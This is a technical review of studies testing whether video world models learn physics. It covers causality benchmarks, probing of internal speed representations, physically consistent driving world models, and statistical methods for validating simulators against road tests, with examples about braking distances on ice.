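All eight models reproduce the final state of connected vessels, which looks the same every time. The low scores are for motion that changes continuously or in an instant. Even these scores overstate physical accuracy, because a video with entirely wrong physics can still get 15 points for consistency. All free-fall videos passed the consistency threshold, so their average total of 26.6 corresponds to a physics score of about 14 to 17.

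Free fall and braking are both cases of constant acceleration, so the same kind of test would work for cars. A car that brakes steadily to a stop covers three quarters of its stopping distance in the first half of the time. If the camera looks from the side, this is true in pixels as well as metres, so a tester could check it without knowing the scale. However, a stop that is too short for the road surface could still pass, because the braking can be steady. A tester could also compare stops from the same speed on ice (μ = 0.2) and dry asphalt (μ = 0.8). The stopping distance on ice should be four times as long, and checking this requires only that both stops are shown at the same scale.

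### Playing videos backwards

*YoCausal* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses reversed recordings to test whether models have learned cause and effect. It adds the same noise to a real video and to its reversed copy and measures how well a model removes it, without having the model generate any video. A larger error means, approximately, that the model assigns the video a lower probability. The test covers 1,232 everyday clips and 13 models.

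The reverse surprise index (RSI) is the share of clips for which the reversed copy has a larger error than the original, so chance level is 50%. A reversed clip can look odd just because things move in an unusual direction. Xie and colleagues therefore used an AI judge to separate clips with a visible cause and effect, such as a hammer breaking a vase, from clips without one, such as a car cruising along a motorway. The causality cognition index (CCI) is the RSI for the first group minus the RSI for the second.

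| | RSI, all clips | RSI, cause visible | RSI, no visible cause | CCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 79.1% | 85.1% | 76.4% | 8.7 |
| LTX-Video 2B | 58.9% | 58.0% | 58.2% | −0.2 |
| Wan 2.2 14B | 54.2% | 55.7% | 50.2% | 5.5 |
| Wan 2.1 14B | 53.2% | 54.8% | 48.9% | 5.9 |
| Wan 2.1 1.3B | 45.5% | 46.9% | 41.6% | 5.4 |

LTX-Video has the highest RSI of the 13 models, but visible causes make no difference to it. Xie and colleagues conclude that a model can be sensitive to the direction of time without being sensitive to causes. Wan 2.1 14B has the highest CCI, about two thirds of the human value. This comparison overstates its performance, because it prefers the correct direction on only 54.8% of clips with a visible cause, compared with 85.1% for people. The smallest Wan model has nearly the same CCI even though it more often prefers the reversed version of such clips. If the two groups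 of clips were equally large, chance could move a CCI by about 6 points in either direction.

HunyuanVideo's results show a deeper problem with the measure. Its overall RSI of 52% is close to chance, but it averages 86.5% on human actions with 25.8% on 500 general clips. A model with no sense of time would score about 50% on both. Something other than cause and effect, perhaps how sharp or smooth the frames are at each moment, must make reversed general clips easier for it to denoise. This could also raise scores elsewhere. Still, when 40 people compared new videos generated by the 13 models for plausible cause and effect, their ranking agreed fairly well with the benchmark's (rank correlation of 0.67).

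Xie and colleagues limit "causality" to visible sequences in which one event leads to another, and explicitly exclude interventions. A good score therefore does not show that a model would generate a longer stopping distance on ice. Their finding that larger models tend to rank higher does not contradict Kang and colleagues, because the clips show everyday events like those in the models' training data.

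### Reading speed from inside the model

A model's output can be wrong even if the model has the right information internally. Researchers look for that information with probes. A linear probe is a simple formula that estimates a quantity from the numbers inside one layer of the network:

$$\hat v = w \cdot h + b$$

The researcher fits the weights *w* and the constant *b* to estimate speed from a layer's internal values *h*, using clips whose true speed *v* is known. If the estimate is also accurate on new clips, the layer contains the speed in an easily readable form.

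Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, probed small versions of three video diffusion models, Wan, LTX and CogVideoX. They ran the generation process backwards from real clips to find the internal states the model would pass through. On two collections of events, a probe on Wan's states told possible events from impossible ones 81% of the time on average. The best comparison model, trained to predict features of video rather than generate it, reached 71%. Probing the compressed video that the diffusion models receive as input gave 50%, which is chance, so the distinction arises inside the network.

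They also used Kang and colleagues' clips of falling balls. Probes recovered the starting position almost perfectly from all three models. For the starting speed, the probes explained 88% of the variation in Wan and at least 99% in the other two.

This shows that the models represent speed, but not that they have learned a law connecting speed to what happens next. A model that imitates the closest training clip would also need to represent speed, to find a clip in which the ball moves about as fast. Both sides of the debate would therefore expect probes to recover speed accurately.

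A quantity that a researcher can read from a model may also play no part in generating the video. Esmati and colleagues added noise to one of Wan's 30 layers at a time and measured how much less plausible the videos became. Plausibility was easiest to read around layer 22, but noise did the most damage around layers 3 to 5. They suggest that the model establishes physical structure early and that this structure becomes readable in later layers. Noise in an early layer also passes through every later one and can spoil the whole picture, which could explain the result more simply. They measured plausibility with probes, so any mistakes the probes make affect the results. They acknowledge that being able to read a quantity from a model does not imply that the model represents a physical law.

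A more specific intervention would change only the speed. A researcher could shift the internal values along *w* until the probe reads 15 m/s instead of 10 m/s, then let the model generate a full stop. If the model uses this speed according to the law, the stopping distance should be 2.25 times as long (1.5² = 2.25). If the distance doesn't change, the model is using something other than this speed to generate the stop.

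Li and colleagues ran a related test on inputs instead of internal values. They gave their models the lamp's length as a number, along with a picture that showed a different length. Switching from the numbers for a short lamp to those for a long one should have changed the period by 17%. In Wan's videos, the period changed by a median of 0.31%, so Wan took the length from the picture. An equivalent test for a driving model would pair a prompt that mentions ice with an image of a dry road.

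### What carries over to driving

None of these studies tested a driving world model, and most used a fixed camera and a few objects. Kang and colleagues' clean results on rolling balls therefore cannot be used to estimate an error rate for traffic, but they can suggest where to expect errors.

If a model is trained on thousands of hours of ordinary driving, such driving is well within the range of its training data, where errors shrink as data and models grow. A junction with a new arrangement of familiar vehicles resembles Kang and colleagues' new combinations of objects, so more varied training scenes should help.

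Dangerous driving is different, partly because recorded drives contain so few crashes. A fleet's recordings may also include every speed and every surface, but not every combination of the two. Careful drivers slow down on ice, so 15 m/s on ice falls outside the data, like the collision speeds at which Kang and colleagues found large errors. More footage of careful drivers would not add that combination.

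The lamp experiments suggest that a model with broad earlier training can learn a weak effect from few examples and extend it somewhat beyond them. However, when Li and colleagues trained Wan on a block that rocks and hits the floor, the model reproduced at most 31% of the sudden loss of rotation at each impact. Like a car crash, these impacts last only an instant, whereas swinging affects every frame.

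Li and colleagues also varied the number of new frames in each generated piece. With fewer frames per piece, the lamp's swing in Wan's videos died down up to about twice as fast. Closed-loop driving simulators restart generation often, every half second in the WorldLens test, so testers should check whether a car's braking also depends on how often generation restarts.

VehDyn's simulated drives would allow a direct test of whether a video model has learned physical laws or familiar cases. A tester could train a model on its clips but leave out emergency braking at 72 and 108 km/h on wet stone (μ = 0.5), then have the model generate a stop from 72 km/h on that surface. The correct stopping distance is about 41 m. In the nearest remaining clips, the car stops in about 23 m from 54 km/h on wet stone and about 34 m from 72 km/h on dry stone. If the model copied either clip, its car would stop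 at least 7 m too early.

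## Can physical consistency be trained, and does it make a model more useful?

Further training raised the scores of video models on VehDyn and CrashTwin, but a model can improve on clips like those it trained on without becoming more useful for building or testing cars. Two projects from 2026 added a physical component to a driving world model and compared the model with and without it. Other studies have measured whether decisions made with a world model also work outside it.

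### Correcting an impossible path before drawing it

A planner or traffic program can give a world model paths that put two cars in the same place at the same time. Many driving world models then try to draw what the input demands, and the cars deform or merge. *Toward Physically Consistent Driving Video World Models under Challenging Trajectories* describes a model, PhyGenesis, that corrects the paths first. Its developers, at Zhejiang University, the carmaker Xiaomi and two other institutions, divided the work between two networks:

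1. A correction network receives the planned ground positions of the vehicles, the first camera images and a map. For every vehicle and time step, it outputs a position in three dimensions and three rotation angles.
2. Software draws the corrected vehicles as boxes in each camera's view, and a video generator built on Wan2.1 turns the boxes and the first images into footage.

The correction network trains on pairs of impossible and possible paths. To create them, the developers made cars in CARLA leave their route or drive at the wrong speed, recorded the resulting crashes, and edited a copy of each recording. In the copy, every vehicle keeps the speed it had just before the impact, so it passes through whatever it hit. The network receives the edited paths and learns to output the recorded ones. In one example, a planned path leads through a guardrail, and the network returns a path on which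 the car hits the guardrail and stops.

The video generator trains only on correct paths. Half of its training samples come from 4.6 hours of nuScenes drives and half from 9.7 hours of simulated collisions and road departures.

The only mistake in the training pairs is vehicles failing to react to an impact. No pair shows a car braking harder than its tyres allow, so the network is not trained to lengthen a 14 m stop on ice.

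The developers compared PhyGenesis with three earlier driving models on ordinary nuScenes drives, simulated crashes of the ego vehicle and simulated crashes of a nearby vehicle. They corrupted the crash paths in the same way as in training. PhyGenesis scored 0.71 for physics on the ego vehicle's crashes and 0.87 on the nearby vehicle's, while the best earlier model scored 0.60 and 0.70.

These scores come from WorldModelBench's trained judge, which was wrong on at least 24% of physics labels in its own test. Two of the four answers averaged into the score also concern image quality. PhyGenesis received 71% and 66% of human votes on the two crash sets, but people were voting for the video with the highest visual quality, and each comparison covered only five scenes.

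The rivals had trained mostly on safe drives, so PhyGenesis also had more relevant training footage. When all four models received the true crash paths, which need no correction, PhyGenesis still led by 0.69 to 0.58 on the ego vehicle's crashes and by 0.83 to 0.75 on the other crashes. Its car also followed the true path more closely, as measured by software that recovers the camera's motion from the video. Much of its lead therefore comes from the generator and its training data.

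### Making depth and motion agree

*PhysWAM* (2026) tackles a different problem. Its model, from the University of Southern California and two Toyota companies, generates video from three cameras, a depth map for every frame and the path of the ego vehicle. Because it outputs a path, it can also serve as a planner. Such a model usually learns by comparing each output with its own reference, so the depth can imply one motion of the car and the path another. PhysWAM adds a training term that links the two:

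1. Software turns the generated depth map of a future frame into points in three dimensions.
2. It uses the generated motion of the car to place these points in the coordinates of the starting moment.
3. It places the lidar measurements from the same future moment in those coordinates too, using the recorded motion.
4. The training penalises the distance between matching points.

In simplified form, the term is

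$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \rho\left(\lVert \hat T \hat P_i - T P_i \rVert\right)$$

where P̂ is a generated point, T̂ the generated motion, and P and T are the lidar point and the recorded motion. The function ρ grows with the square of the distance up to half a metre and in proportion to it beyond that, which limits the influence of large errors.

Suppose the car actually drives 10 m and a lamp post is then 20 m ahead, 30 m from the start. If the model moves the car 12 m but still shows the post 20 m ahead, it places the post 32 m from the start, and the term penalises the 2 m error. If it moves the car 12 m and shows the post 18 m ahead, the post is still 30 m from the start, and the term adds no penalty because depth and motion agree. The other training terms still penalise the difference from the recording.

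The table compares both models with versions that lack one component. The PhyGenesis results are for the ego vehicle's crashes.

| Component | Measure | Without | With | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhyGenesis: path correction | Distance from the true path | 1.78 | 0.65 | Close to the trained quantity |
| PhyGenesis: path correction | Physics score | 0.65 | 0.71 | AI judge |
| PhyGenesis: crash footage | Physics score | 0.71 | 0.71 | AI judge |
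| PhyGenesis: crash footage | FVD | 82 | 72 | Resemblance to reference video |
| PhysWAM: linked depth and motion | Relative depth error after 2 s | 0.193 | 0.175 | Close to the trained quantity |
| PhysWAM: linked depth and motion | NAVSIM planning score | 89.6 | 91.4 | Separate planning test |
| PhysWAM: linked depth and motion | HUGSIM driving score | 33.4 | 35.5 | Closed loop, unfamiliar simulator |

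Removing the crash footage did not change the judge's physics score, but people preferred the full model. When they chose among the three versions of PhyGenesis, the full model got 55% of the votes, the version without crash footage 27% and the version without path correction 19%. Either the crash footage mainly improves how the video looks, or the judge's score does not capture the physical improvement.

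PhysWAM's modest results on HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that reconstructs recorded streets, are the most persuasive in the table because the model was not trained there and the score depends on driving. Each version was trained only once, so it is unknown how much the scores would vary between runs. The paper also notes that the gain might come from lidar supervision in metres rather than from linking depth to motion. Testing this would require training a version with separate lidar terms for depth and motion.

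The linked term had no measurable effect on FVD, so a tester who relied on that score would have missed the improvement in the planning tests.

PhysWAM's training term covers geometry but not grip or mass. It also applies only along recorded paths, so it is an open question whether depth and motion still agree when a command takes the car off those paths. In one failure, the model drew a stopped minivan at constant size, planned as if the minivan were pulling away, and hit it after 3.7 seconds. Vista made a similar mistake when it kept the pedestrian dummy at a constant distance.

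### Better pictures and better decisions

*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether visual quality makes a world model more useful. In the tests, an agent proposes several plans, the world model generates a video of each, and the agent scores the videos and carries out the best plan. The agent then observes the result and repeats the process. The tasks involved simulated homes and a simulated robot arm, not roads.

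In one task, an agent had to identify a partly hidden object and could move around to get a better view. It succeeded in 50.3% of 551 episodes without a world model and in 58.3% with the video generator Wan2.1. Training Wan2.1 on examples that pair actions with the resulting views raised the success rate to 62.6%.

Zhang and colleagues found that success rose with controllability, meaning how closely the generated view matched the true view after the same action. Good-looking videos did not guarantee success. Their measure of controllability compares images, so it also depends partly on picture quality. The commercial generator Runway Gen4 had the highest success rate in this task (64.8%) without the additional training, so a model could be useful without precise action inputs.

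The robot arm is the harder test of physics because it has to touch and move objects. On that task, the best world model raised a vision-language planner's success rate only from 44.5% to 46.5%, or four more successes in 200 episodes. A weaker planner gained much more, from 24.0% to 44.7%. So a world model can help a weak planner avoid bad choices even if the model's physics is too crude to help a better planner. For driving, the indoor results are mostly evidence that moving the camera as commanded matters, and they don't show how much predicting the correct stopping distance would help.

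*WorldArena*, a benchmark for robots, also found that the commercial models with the highest visual scores did not do much better on measures specific to robot tasks.

### NVIDIA's live simulator

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a world model fast enough for live simulation. With one camera, it generates 68 frames per second on a single graphics processor. It runs inside AlpaSim, an open-source driving simulator. AlpaSim calculates where the ego vehicle and the traffic go and gives the world model a drawing of the lanes, with a box for each road user. The world model turns the drawing into camera images, a driving policy uses them to choose the ego vehicle's next path, and the cycle repeats.

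As in WorldLens, a conventional program determines how vehicles move, so good results in this simulator cannot show that the world model has learned how cars brake. The four-camera version generates images in blocks of 533 milliseconds, and AlpaSim has to fix all paths for each block in advance. A car at 15 m/s travels 8 m before the policy or the traffic can respond to anything new.

NVIDIA's researchers tested OmniDreams by running four driving policies through 501 scenes twice, once with images from OmniDreams and once with images from NuRec, which reconstructs recorded scenes from 3D Gaussians. Ranked by collisions and road departures, the policies came out in the same order both times. The researchers take this as direct evidence that OmniDreams is a faithful proxy for the real world.

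The evidence is weaker than that, because the reference was another simulator, NuRec. Three of the four policies are also the same network with four, two or one camera, so even an inaccurate simulator could rank them correctly. The researchers argue that NuRec is a good substitute for real driving near the recorded path, and they counted incidents only while the car was within 4 m of it. Farther away, OmniDreams has a much better FVD than NuRec, but there is no evidence that the policies behave there as they would on a real road.

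Realism scores track usefulness only loosely. Switching to a faster decoder, the part of the model that produces the final pixels, worsened FVD (a realism score where lower is better) from 24.8 to 45.4, but a vehicle detector's score on the images fell only from 0.400 to 0.376.

### How an imperfect model can still teach steering

In the world model of Goff and colleagues, the car moves sideways less than commanded, yet a policy trained in it later steered real cars. During training, the policy steers and the world model generates the resulting images. The world model also outputs a path back to a good position, using frames from the end of the recorded drive as a target, and the policy learns to imitate this path.

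This method tolerates errors in how far the images show the car to have moved. If the simulated car should be 0.5 m too far right but the images show 0.4 m, the right response is still to steer left. Goff and colleagues also varied how the simulated vehicle responds to steering, including delays and wind, so the policy could not depend on one exact response. They limited the information the policy receives from the images to about 700 bits, to keep it from exploiting visual artefacts.

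Three policies were compared in MetaDrive, a conventional simulator that was not used to train any of them. One learned only from recorded drives, one in a simulator that shifts the camera within recorded footage, and one in the world model.

| Test | Recorded drives | Shifted footage | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned to a good lane position | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completed a lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
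| Average path error on recorded drives | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

The policy with the smallest error on recorded drives failed most of the driving tests. Its training had never included recovering from its own mistakes, which a test on recorded drives does not require.

Goff and colleagues then gave the other two policies to 500 users of openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software. Over about two months, the policy trained with the world model was active for 52.5% of the distance and the one trained with shifted footage for 48.1%. These figures show that drivers found the system usable but do not measure safety. A conventional system controlled the speed, so the experiment tested only steering. It provides no evidence that a policy could learn emergency braking from a world model that simulates tire grip incorrectly.

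### Errors that cancel and errors that reverse the choice

Whether an error matters to a planner depends on how it affects the alternatives. Let J be the true value of an action and e the error in the model's prediction of that value. For two actions *a* and *b*, the predicted difference is

$$[J(a) - J(b)] + [e(a) - e(b)]$$

An error reverses the order of the two actions only if it favours the worse one by more than the true difference between them, so an error that is the same for both has no effect, however large it is.

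Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s on ice (μ = 0.2) towards a stationary lorry 40 m ahead, and the next lane is free. Full braking takes 57 m, so the car would hit the lorry at about 8 m/s. Moving 3 m sideways with all the available grip takes about 2.5 seconds and 37 m, so the car would narrowly miss the lorry.

A model that makes every distance 10% too long shows the lorry at 44 m, the swerve at 41 m and the stop at 63 m. The planner still chooses correctly. But a model that ignores the ice shows the car stopping after 14 m. Braking then looks safe, so a planner that prefers to stay in its lane will brake and cause the crash.

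Traffic that does not react can cause similar reversals. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) gives an example in which a simulated ego vehicle stops at an intersection when the light turns yellow, and the car behind does not react and drives into it. In such a simulation, a policy that correctly stopped would be hit, while one that drove on would avoid the collision.

By contrast, *ProWorld* (2026), a study of robots, found errors that mostly preserve the ranking of policies. It compared success rates in generated video with real ones for 12 pairs of policy and task. The generated rate was about 0.82 times the real rate plus 10.5 percentage points. At that rate, a policy that really succeeds 20% of the time appears to succeed 27% of the time, and one that really succeeds 80% of the time appears to succeed 76% of the time. The gap shrinks from 60 points to 49, but the better policy stays ahead. Before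 the researchers added footage of failures to the training data, the 20% policy would have appeared to succeed 34% of the time. The added footage thus reduced the model's bias towards success, much as crash footage did in driving models.

### Comparing generated drives with road results

A simulator that halves every policy's crash rate still ranks the policies correctly, but it makes them look twice as safe as they are. A developer can still use it to choose between two versions of a policy, but proving that a car is safe requires comparing the simulated results with driving on real roads.

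The clearest published comparison for driving is in *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0*, where six versions of a policy ranked in the same order in the generated world and in real vehicles. This would happen by chance only once in 720 cases. The correlations are less certain, because with six versions the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.88 runs from about 0.24 to 0.99. The paper reports two types of mistake, dangerous lane changes and late braking, and presents them as examples, so the match may be worse for other mistakes.

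Another way to check a simulator is to measure how much it alone changes a planner's output. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) compared a planner's output on real camera frames with its output on the simulator's version of the same frames. The end points of the four-second plans differed by a median of 0.15 m, and the decision to go or stop agreed in 99.0% of frames. Following the recorded human path also completed all 90 test events in the simulator, so the simulator did not cause failures by itself. But other road users replay their recorded paths, so the simulator could still penalise a correct stop at a yellow light.

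Other developers have published less. *X-World 1.6* (2026) reports that road testers noticed that a policy improved after training in a world model, but gives no road measurements. According to the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International, Wayve found in early studies that tests in GAIA-3 closely mirror real driving results. Judging this claim would require knowing how many policies and events Wayve compared and how large the differences were.

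Waymo calls simulation one of three pillars of its approach to safety. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that large simulator models train smaller ones, which run simulations at massive scale. A separate system in the car checks each planned path. These accounts describe how Waymo uses simulation but don't measure how closely its simulated results match real driving.

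### Using road tests to correct a simulator

Developers can also combine a biased simulator with a limited number of road tests. *Sim2Val* (2025) does this with a statistical method called control variates. The researchers took events from road tests of a driving policy, such as intersections and stops. They replayed two seconds of each recording and then let the policy drive in simulation for eight more. For each event, they measured quantities such as the distance to the nearest road user, both on the road and in the simulation. The standard form of the estimate is

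$$\hat\theta = \bar F_n - \beta\,(\bar G_n - \bar G_N)$$

F̄ₙ is the average road result over *n* events, and Ḡₙ is the average simulated result for the same events. Ḡ_N is the simulated average over a much larger set of other events, and β is a weight that depends on how closely the road and simulated results are related. If the simulator always overestimates the distance by 1 m, the extra metre appears in both simulated averages and cancels.

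The gain depends on the correlation ρ between road and simulated results. With the best β and very many simulated events, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − ρ² times its original value. In a test with planning scores from nuPlan, ρ² was 0.568, which would leave 43% of the variance. Without simulation, a developer would need about 2.3 times as many real measurements for the same precision.

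The method requires the road events and the additional simulated events to come from the same mix of situations, so it is poorly suited to rare crashes. If the road sample contains no crashes, the method cannot show that the simulator makes them too rare.

### Simulation as safety evidence

The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, allows manufacturers to use simulation as part of their safety evidence if they show that it is credible. It lists five properties to assess: what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what expertise its users need, and whether it suits its purpose.

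For a world model, the requirements of accuracy and purpose are the hardest to meet. A model might be good enough to test steering in dry weather but useless for testing emergency braking in winter. A manufacturer that wanted to use generated drives as evidence of safe braking on ice would have to compare stopping distances in the generated video with those measured on a slippery test track. Even if the model ranked six policies correctly on ordinary roads, that comparison would still be needed.
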